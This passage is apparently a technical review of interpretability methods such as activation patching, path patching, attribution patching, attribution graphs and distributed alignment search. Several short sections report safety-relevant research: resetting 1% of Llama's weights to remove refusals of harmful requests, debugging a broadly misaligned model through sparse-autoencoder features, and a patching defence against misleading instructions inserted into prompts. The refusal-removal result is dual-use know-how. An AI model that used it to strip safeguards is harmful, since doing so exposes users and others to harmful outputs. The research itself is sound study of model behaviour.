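When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the trace has to cover hundreds of tokens of its own output. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B twice on each of a set of arithmetic word problems, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once asking for only the answer. They then copied the vector at a single reasoning token into the same layer of the answer-only run, at the last token of the prompt, so the two positions don't correspond as they would in an ordinary trace.

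Llama solved 8.7% of the problems when answering directly and 84.6% with written reasoning. For 99.5% of problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, including nearly all of those where the written reasoning had failed. The number of attempts makes this figure less impressive. The team patched about half the layers, so a chain of 180 tokens gave nearly 2,900 attempts. If each attempt independently had only a 0.2% chance of success, about 99.7% of problems would still have at least one success.

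The success rate per patch is more informative. In Llama it was 19.6% in the early layers, 31.4% in the middle layers and 30.0% in the late layers. It fell from 33.6% for the first quarter of the reasoning to 22.0% for the last. Patches using vectors taken from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for vectors taken from the numbers going into a calculation.

Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that individual vectors contain information that helps solve the problem. But many patches may have worked by making the model reason in writing, despite the instruction to give only the answer. Patched runs were correct 62.5% of the time when they produced a full written solution, but only 10.8% of the time when they gave just a final answer, which is not much better than without a patch. This would also explain why early tokens work best, since they come from where the model starts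 to set out its reasoning.

A control with random vectors of the same length supports a more limited version of the team's conclusion. When random vectors replaced the ones that had worked, 20.7% of the patches still gave the right answer. Most successes therefore depended on what the vector contained, but this control can't show whether the vector contained the solution or just a tendency to write out the steps. Vectors from the reasoning for a different problem would be a better test.

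Patching every token of a long chain is also slow. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches the output of each attention head separately, and this took about 29.6 seconds per token on one GPU. At that rate, a chain of 200 tokens takes more than an hour and a half. Because results for single tokens were noisy, the paper averages them by part of speech.

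Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, limited the computation by patching only three late layers, which let them cover 25 tasks. On average, 17% of the reasoning vectors produced the right answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen. For each question, they averaged the vectors that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had failed. They then turned the last vector of the answer-only prompt to point in the resulting direction, without changing its length.

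This raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for written reasoning, and the model wrote only about 19 tokens per question. But Mehrafarin and Konstas had to know the right answers to sort the vectors. On a yes-or-no question, the vectors that worked are those that led to the correct option, so their average may just push the model towards that option. When the researchers averaged the directions across all the questions in a task, the gain disappeared.

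## From layers to heads, neurons and features

A cell in the patching grid covers everything the model has computed at one position up to one layer. In GPT-2 small, each layer adds the outputs of 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons to that position, so finding the right cell still leaves many candidates. Patching heads or neurons one at a time narrows them down but doesn't show how each one affects the answer. In the name task, restoring an S-inhibition head helps because the name movers in later layers use its output. The size of the effect alone doesn't show whether the head works this way or raises the score of "Mary" directly.

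### Path patching

Path patching tests a connection by changing what one component sends to another while holding the other routes fixed. An attention head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at each position it can attend to. The match between the query and each key sets that position's attention weight, and the head adds up the values using these weights. A lower head can therefore influence a higher one through the higher head's queries, keys or values.

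Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the circuit for the name task. They paired each prompt with one that had three unrelated random names. To test the connection from a sender head to a receiver, they did the following:

1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output taken from the random-name run and every other head held at its original output. Record the input that now reaches the receiver.
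3. Run the original prompt once more with this recorded input at the receiver, and let everything after it compute as usual.

The change in the logit difference measures the connection. Because the second step recomputes the MLPs, the connection includes routes through MLPs but not through other heads.

The team worked backwards from the output. They first made the logits the receiver and found that patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most, which identified the name movers. The four S-inhibition heads stood out when the receiver was the name movers' queries, and the duplicate token and induction heads stood out when it was the S-inhibition heads' values. Working backwards also saves computation because it avoids testing every connection between heads. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, or 28,512 connections if queries, keys and values count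 separately.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. The researcher lists the paths that should matter, feeds the original text through those and a different text through all the others, and measures how much the output changes:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the unlisted paths patched) / (average change with all paths patched)

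Researchers tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head helps predict "athan". In this account, a head in an earlier layer records at each token which token came before it. The induction head then attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current token, and copies that token.

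In a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the effect of the two induction heads. Adding paths through first-layer heads that read the same token raised this to 48.6%, and letting the heads match up to three tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. The team then looked for words that the patched model predicted worse than the original did. Many had appeared earlier in the text, whether or not they completed a pattern. One of the two heads seemed to raise the probability of repeated words in general, and including the paths for this brought the total to 73.5%.

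A high proportion shows that the listed paths are enough to produce the behaviour on the texts tested, but the model may also have unlisted paths that can produce it.

### Estimating every patch at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component, which becomes impractical for small units. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt. They build on attribution patching, a method Neel Nanda described in 2022 that estimates the effects of patching all the components together.

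Let S be the score as a function of one internal state, with the rest of the corrupted run held as it was. The exact effect of restoring that state is S(clean state) − S(corrupted state). If S is close to a straight line between the two, its slope at the corrupted state is enough to predict the difference:

effect ≈ (clean state − corrupted state) · gradient of the score

The dot means multiplying each number's change by its own slope and adding up the results. The states come from one clean run and one corrupted run, and the gradients for every component come from a single backward pass through the corrupted run. The whole calculation therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

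Suppose a state consists of two numbers, x and y, which are (1, 2) in the corrupted run and (3, 1) in the clean one, and the score is S = 0.46x + 0.02x² − 0.2y. At the corrupted state the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), so the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2. The exact effect is 1.36 − 0.08 = 1.28. The estimate is 6% too low because S curves slightly in x.

Attention can produce much larger errors. Suppose a name mover adds 4 times its attention weight on "Mary" to the logit difference. That weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s measures how much better "Mary" matches the query than the alternatives do. The weight is 0.998 in the clean run, where s is 6, and 0.119 in the corrupted run, where s is −2.

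Breaking this head by moving s from 6 to −2 changes the logit difference by 4 × (0.119 − 0.998), or −3.51. But at s = 6 the weight is so close to 1 that small changes in s hardly affect it. The gradient there is 0.0099, so the estimated change is −8 × 0.0099, or −0.08. A researcher relying on this estimate would probably discard the head, even though it accounts for most of the answer.

The estimate for restoring uses the gradient in the corrupted run instead. At s = −2 the gradient is 0.42, so the estimate is 8 × 0.42 = 3.36, close to the true 3.51. Comparing the estimates in both directions therefore catches some of these failures and takes little compute, though both estimates can fail if each run is on a flat part of the curve.

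### Correcting the estimate

Several corrections use more information about the curve between the two states. Applied to breaking the invented name mover, they give these results:

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | −3.51 |
| Attribution patching | −0.08 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | −3.36 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | −3.55 |
| AtP\*, with attention recomputed | −3.51 |
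| Second-order correction, 1 step | −0.39 |
| Second-order correction, 5 steps | −3.68 |

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that the midpoint gradient, taken halfway between the two states, comes closer to the exact effect than the usual gradient does. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the states. The result still depends on the path between the states, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, and each extra point needs its own forward and backward pass.

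AtP\*, the improved method from Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the attention weights with the swapped query or key, then uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes. The result is exact in the example because everything after the attention weight is linear, which is rarely true in a real model.

AtP\* also addresses cases where a component's effects by different routes nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, for a total of 0.2. If the method overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total falls to 0.02. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking one route reveals the effect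 of the other. This takes an extra backward pass per layer.

They recommend patching components exactly in order of their estimated effect, largest first. This identifies components that the estimates ranked too high. They then patch random groups of the remaining components and check whether the score changes, to look for important components that the estimates ranked too low.

The second-order correction in the table comes from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. It adds a term for how the gradient itself changes:

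effect ≈ δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the state, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The extra term takes one more backward pass, because it uses only the curvature in the direction of δ, not all of H. In the two-number example, it adds 0.08 and makes the estimate exact. For the saturated head, the estimate from a single step is still far too small, but dividing the change into five steps brings it within 5%.

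Even when the extra term doesn't correct an estimate, its size can indicate that the estimate is unreliable. Zhang and Wang divide the term's size by the original estimate to get a reliability score, which is 0.07 in the two-number example and about 4 for the saturated head. Values near or above 1 mean that the error may be as large as the estimate. A researcher can therefore estimate every component with little computation, then use the extra computation only on those with high scores.

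In models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from nonlinear steps later in the network. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with the curvature that mattered, and correcting for it alone made the estimates worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step correction reduced the error by up to 82%. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task at that scale.

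### Comparing the methods on a benchmark

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, tests how well these methods find circuits. Each method ranks the components of a model, or the connections between them (edges). The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, replaces everything else with states from a counterfactual prompt, and calculates

faithfulness = [LD(circuit) − LD(nothing kept)] / [LD(full model) − LD(nothing kept)]

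(This is not the R² that researchers also call faithfulness when they score input tokens.) The circuit performance ratio, or CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance, or CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | Name task, GPT-2 small | Name task, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
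|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| The same, with gradients averaged between inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| The same, with gradients averaged between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Random order | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

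Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen. The benchmark team used fewer examples for it because it was slow, which may explain part of the gap. Exact patching also measures each edge separately, so it may not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges together. Whole components score badly partly because including a component adds all its outgoing edges to the size that MIB counts.

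Averaging gradients between inputs performed best overall. Averaging them between activations was sometimes better, but the number of passes this needs grows with the number of layers as well as the number of steps. With five steps and Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, it needs about 160 passes instead of five.

The learned mask takes a different approach. It trains a number between 0 and 1 for each edge, and the training keeps the model's behaviour while pushing as many of these numbers as possible towards 0. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, developed a version that learns a ranking for all circuit sizes at once. At each training step it does the following:

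1. Choose a random circuit size, k.
2. Turn the components' current scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component's output mixed from its own value and its value on the counterfactual prompt, in proportion to its weight.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model favours the original answer more.

The method came first on MIB's official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score only about 1, so the method's circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, presumably because they leave out components that work against that answer. Because the training directly increases the logit difference, the result shows that the method is good at finding helpful components, but not that its circuits behave like the model.

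Arora and colleagues recognise this problem with CPR and also note that it gives most of its weight to large circuits, so a random ranking scores about 0.25 from the step between 50% and 100% alone. They therefore propose compactness, a score that counts how often a circuit favours the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. On this measure, their method did better than integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly worse for others. The methods they compared agreed fairly well about attention heads and disagreed mostly about MLPs, so it is more important to check claims about MLPs by exact patching.

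The same procedure can rank a model's weights. The team looked for the weight changes that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests, and reset 1% of its weights to their values from before instruction training. The model's helpfulness score on harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its accuracy on maths problems stayed about the same (79.5% against 81.0%).

### Attribution graphs

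Heads and MLPs are still large units, and their roles are often hard to describe. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, uses features instead. Its replacement model has a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the output of every MLP from a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Researchers name the features by looking at the texts that activate them.

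The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. In a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones.

To study a particular prompt, the team therefore adds error nodes to the replacement model to supply whatever part of each MLP's output the features failed to reproduce. The team also fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. These changes guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the replacement works in the same way.

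Fixing these parts makes the interactions between features linear. If a feature has an activation of 3 and the weight from it to a second feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the second feature's input. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges, which form paths from the prompt's tokens to the output. A full graph can have millions of edges, so software removes the least influential nodes and edges. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

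Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". The team tested these steps by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When the team replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

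The Anthropic team also found features for possible rhymes at the line break of a couplet, before the model had started the second line. Changing these features altered the rhyme only when the change was made at the line break. This result resembles what Ma and Rui found in Gemma-3-27B, though the features appeared in only about half the poems the Anthropic team examined.

Tests like the Dallas one are essential because the graph describes the replacement model rather than the original. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature in the original model. Changes to features also had similar effects in the two models one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers. The interventions in *Circuit Tracing* also kept attention fixed, so they could not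 reveal effects that depend on changes in attention.

The most serious limitation is that the attention weights are fixed. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model came to attend there. Likewise, for a multiple-choice question, it shows the model copying the letter B but not how the model identified B as the right answer. Researchers can investigate such cases by path patching into a head's queries and keys.

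Error nodes can also hide the computation. When the team traced Claude's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph also omits inactive features, even though the model may answer a question because something has switched off a "can't answer" feature. Features can be narrower than their labels suggest. Claude completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.

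Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, so they show what the method can find, not its typical results.

### Neurons or learned features

Researchers train separate networks to find features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Besides transcoders, they often use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Both take a lot of compute to train and leave errors the features don't explain. It is also uncertain whether they provide better units of analysis than the model's own neurons.

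Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Earlier studies used the numbers after an MLP's second matrix multiplication, which mixes the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the numbers before that multiplication, where the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes each number more likely to be meaningful on its own.

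They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, as in "The parents are" against "The parent is". Circuits made from these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from MLP outputs, though still somewhat larger than those made from sparse autoencoder features. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP, a method that treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers during the backward pass, closed the remaining gap and required one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all the behaviour, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it.

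The neuron circuit has no error nodes because it uses the model's own parts. Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas analysis in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state. But even a small circuit can be hard to understand, since each neuron may do other things on other prompts. Subject-verb agreement is also simpler than many behaviours that researchers want to explain.

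A second part of MIB supports the doubts about learned features. For multiple-choice science questions, Mueller and colleagues tried to isolate the part of a Llama-3.1 state that records the position of the right answer. By selecting individual coordinates of the residual stream, they could change this position as predicted in 82% of cases at the best layer, compared with 67% using sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues recommend a different alternative to learned features, MLP neurons.

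A researcher studying a single behaviour can start with neurons and avoid training a transcoder. Learned features are more useful when someone has already trained them for the model, or when the researcher doesn't know what to look for and needs units with readable labels.

### Finding features behind misaligned answers

OpenAI has used learned features in this exploratory way. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. Then they estimated how much each feature (which they call a latent) had contributed to each answer:

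contribution ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's state at one token of the prompt, ā is the average state over many prompts, d is the feature's direction and g is the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the answer is more probable. The formula is attribution patching with ā as the replacement state. It gives a high score to a feature that is unusually active and makes the answer more likely.

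The researchers usually work with about 2 million features, too many to test individually, so they selected 100. They averaged each feature's contribution over the prompt, subtracted the average for the acceptable answer from the average for the misaligned one, and took the features with the largest differences. They then strengthened each of the 100 in a separate, well-behaved model or suppressed it in the misaligned one, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers.

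More of these features changed the model's behaviour than in a comparison group of 100 features, chosen because their activity differed most between the two models. The formula also needs only the misaligned model, which helps when there is no earlier version for comparison.

A second study used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. The same feature ranked first in both studies. Strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. The team named it the "provocative" feature because it was most active on heated political writing and strengthening it made the model's answers provocative and extreme.

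Suppressing a feature in the misaligned model is better evidence that it caused a behaviour than strengthening it, which shows only that it can. The shared feature may also reflect tone more than a common cause, since a model pushed towards inflammatory language could score worse on both tests. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that their formula fails where the gradient is taken on a plateau, as with the saturated name mover, so a feature missing from the top 100 may still have contributed to the answers.

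## Testing what information a located state carries

A trace can show that a state matters without showing what it contains. Suppose a researcher replaces the state at "Needle" in "The country of the Space Needle is" with the state at "Tower" from "The city of the Eiffel Tower is". If the copied state carries the landmark, the model should answer "France". If it already carries the answer to the first prompt, the model should answer "Paris". If it carries nothing that later layers use, the model should still answer "the United States".

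The test works because the two prompts differ in both the landmark and the question, so each hypothesis about the state predicts a different answer. If the prompts differed only in the landmark, the first two hypotheses would predict the same word, and the test could not distinguish them.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

The theory behind such tests treats both the network and the hypothesis as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. A network has millions of variables and a short algorithm has a few. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if its variables match up with parts of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition in a form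 that amounts to this:

translation of (the network run with a change) = the algorithm run with (the translation of that change)

An interchange intervention is a patch whose result the algorithm predicts in advance.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab applies this to the adding network described earlier, to test the hypothesis that one state holds the sum of the first two numbers. On the inputs 1, 3, 5, that sum is 4 and the output is 9. On 4, 5, 6, the sum of the first two numbers is 9. Replacing the 4 with this 9 makes the algorithm output 9 + 5 = 14, so if the hypothesis is right, the same swap in the network should also give 14.

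The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The last column below gives the accuracy that each kind of state would produce if all the inputs were random digits from 0 to 9:

| What the state holds | Output after the swap | Accuracy over random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 | 100% |
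| First number only | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 | 10% |
| Sum of all three | 15 | 10% |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 | 6.7% |

The wrong hypotheses score low here because sums take many values. In a task with only two possible answers, they would match far more often, so an accuracy of 70% or 80% might be very weak evidence for a hypothesis.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network. The search can fail if it covers only single neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network that stores whether two inputs are equal in a pair of neurons, max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both neurons are 0 when the inputs are equal. When x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the first neuron is 0 and the second is 1. Copying only the first neuron's value into this run from a run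 with equal inputs changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs, but copying both values makes the rest of the network compute as if the inputs were equal.

### One prompt's question with another's story

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) applied this kind of test to 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They built 15 tasks that require the model to find something in a text, including answering questions about a story, translating names and reading computer code.

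They describe each prompt as a table plus a query. One story is about Christopher, a veterinarian in Valencia, so its table gives "Valencia" the role "city", "Christopher" the role "main character" and "veterinarian" the role "job". The question "What is the city of the story?" becomes a query for the entry with the role "city". Any query in a task works on any table in the same task, so the correct answer for every combination is known.

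The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of one prompt into the same place in another. Suppose the first prompt asks for the city in the Valencia story, and the second asks for the main character in a story about Bob in Paris. In Pythia-2.8b, the result depended on the layer:

- Before layer 13, the patch made no difference, and the model answered "Bob".
- At layers 15 and 16, the model answered "Paris", which is the first prompt's question applied to the second prompt's story. It did so as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts.
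- After layer 27, the model mostly answered "Valencia", the first prompt's own answer.

The middle result is the informative one because "Paris" isn't the right answer to either prompt. The patch can't have worked by carrying over a finished answer, so the state must have carried the question in a form that later layers could apply to a different story. The patch also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, which suggests that the state represents the question's meaning rather than its wording or position.

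Variengien and Winsor tested only the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was right more than 70% of the time. In 98 of them, patching the best layer gave the mixed answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives a correct answer. The main exceptions were large models on the task of continuing a repeated pattern of random letters. The 70% threshold is somewhat lenient because the team drew the pairs of prompts at random, and when both prompts ask the same question, the mixed answer is the second prompt's own answer. According to their longer 2023 preprint, the effect on one of the question-answering tasks appeared between 40% and 80% of the way up each model.

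The components that find the answer vary much more from input to input than the layers do. One head in Pythia-2.8b helped retrieve the city only when the city was Cusco. A variable such as "which question" can therefore describe a whole layer's state well even if no fixed set of heads uses it.

The team also used the patch to protect models from misleading instructions inserted into a story. They copied the state from one trusted prompt into other prompts. Pythia-12b's accuracy on the text that misled it most rose from 15.5% to 97.5%, and Pythia-410m's rose from 0% to 70.5%. Without misleading text, the patch lowered Pythia-12b's accuracy from 100% to 98%. Every prompt, including the trusted one, asked for the city, so these results don't show how well the defence would work when the questions vary.

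### Searching for the direction that carries a variable

Swapping a whole state swaps everything in it. To test one variable among several, researchers swap only part of the vector, often its component along a single direction. If v is a vector of length 1, the patch is

new state = base state + (v · source state − v · base state) v

The base is the run being patched, and the source is the run that supplies the new value. The patched state matches the source along v and the base in every perpendicular direction. If a variable needs more than one direction, the same formula applies to each of several perpendicular directions, which together span a subspace.

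Distributed alignment search finds these directions by training, as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the network and the number of directions to swap.
2. Collect pairs of inputs and calculate the output that the algorithm predicts after each swap.
3. Start with random directions and use gradient descent to adjust them until the network's outputs after the swaps come close to the predictions. The network's own weights stay fixed.
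4. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as patching within a transformed set of coordinates, where some coordinates represent each variable and the rest hold activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. The original version requires trial and error to find how many directions a variable needs. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number during training.

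*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the search and found a perfect match in each of two experiments, one for whether two things are equal and one for lexical entailment, which is whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". But the state that matched the entailment variable consisted of separate representations of the words' identities. A state that identifies both words also determines whether one implies the other, so it can pass a test for entailment without storing entailment itself. The equality variable didn't decompose into separate identity representations in this way.

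### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Training the directions introduces a further risk, because the search may find one that gives the predicted output by a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, demonstrates this with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is just x. The table shows the effect of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

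| What the patch copies | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The third number carries the input to the output. The first is disconnected, which means it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, which means it could affect the output but is always 0. Patching along the diagonal between the first two gives the same output as patching the third. The disconnected number differs between the runs, and the patch turns part of that difference into a change in the dormant number. Anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that the diagonal direction carries x.

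Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. The variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause, information that the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. They trained one direction among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer, both at the final token. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activity can't affect its output. The residual stream has no such dimensions, so there the team removed the part of the direction that the name movers' queries can't respond to.

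In the table, a fall of 100% means that the average logit difference between the two names is zero. With a larger fall, the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the intended effect of the patch.

| What the patch copies | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
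| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The trained MLP direction removes nearly half the logit difference, although copying the entire MLP removes none of it. Most of the direction's effect also depends on its disconnected part. The residual stream direction keeps nearly all its effect without its unread part, and it resembles the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78.

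The team then replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and could still find a direction among its neurons, with an even stronger effect. So finding such a direction isn't good evidence of what the trained layer does.

The result was similar for facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching along trained MLP directions could switch the answer for the Eiffel Tower from "Paris" to "Rome", but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part of the direction. The paper also shows that editing a fact with a small change to an MLP's weights is nearly equivalent to this kind of patch, which may explain why such edits can succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

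### The reply from the method's developers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks actually represent information, and argue that Makelov's test would also reject good explanations.

Their example is the third number in the tiny network, the one that carries x. They split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into a part that can't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that can, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the second part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the true direction.

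This result depends on the length of the remaining part, which is less than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov's code does, removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues write that the loss would grow. The hidden numbers become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. But the diagonal direction then also passes the test, because its remaining part points the same way. Without rescaling, both directions fail. Either way, the test can't separate the two directions in this network, whose output is a single number, so the example isn't evidence for or against the test. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, and there the test did give very different results for the two trained directions.

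The reply is more persuasive about scores. Only 4.2% of answers switched, and Wu and colleagues count this as a failure to find anything, since the model gets over 90% of these prompts right. They add that a large percentage fall in logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the other name taking the rest, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. In GPT-2, though, the average difference is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is about 1.6, far more than in this example. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect this large matters, since three components with the same effect could together switch the answer.

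Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiment on facts for training each direction on a single pair of prompts. Such a direction may only bring in the answer from the other prompt, and there is no reason to expect it to work on any other fact.

When they repeated the search on the name task, they got almost the same figures as Makelov's team, switching about 70% of answers in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They also located where the information arrived. A direction in the residual stream entering layer 8 switched about 11% of answers, one in the attention output switched 48%, and one in the stream leaving the layer switched 69%. No single head in the layer was enough on its own. This agrees with the earlier circuit, in which two of the S-inhibition heads are in layer 8, but suggests that more heads contribute.

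The two groups therefore agree on most of the measurements, which leaves the question of whether the model uses the MLP direction when it runs normally. The MLP might carry the variable in two directions whose effects cancel out, which would explain why copying all its neurons does nothing. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, since they expect such pairs in every MLP that lies between two components that pass information along the residual stream. The result with random weights supports their view. A researcher who finds a promising direction among an MLP's neurons should at least patch the whole MLP too, and be suspicious if patching the direction alone has a much larger effect.

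### Nonlinear maps can fit almost anything

Distributed alignment search looks only for directions, so it assumes that the network stores each variable linearly. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, so a researcher could instead transform the state with a more flexible map, such as a second neural network, swap part of the result, and transform it back.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

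- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different states, in every layer.
- Some state in each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

If every input produces a different state, the state identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then act as a lookup table that turns each swap into a state with the required output. In that case, the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

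In practice the maps could fit even networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the name task, using an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. Only the two largest models had learned the task. With a nonlinear map, the swaps reached 100% accuracy in models of every size when their weights were still random. In a small network for comparing pairs of inputs, accuracy with random weights was over 80%.

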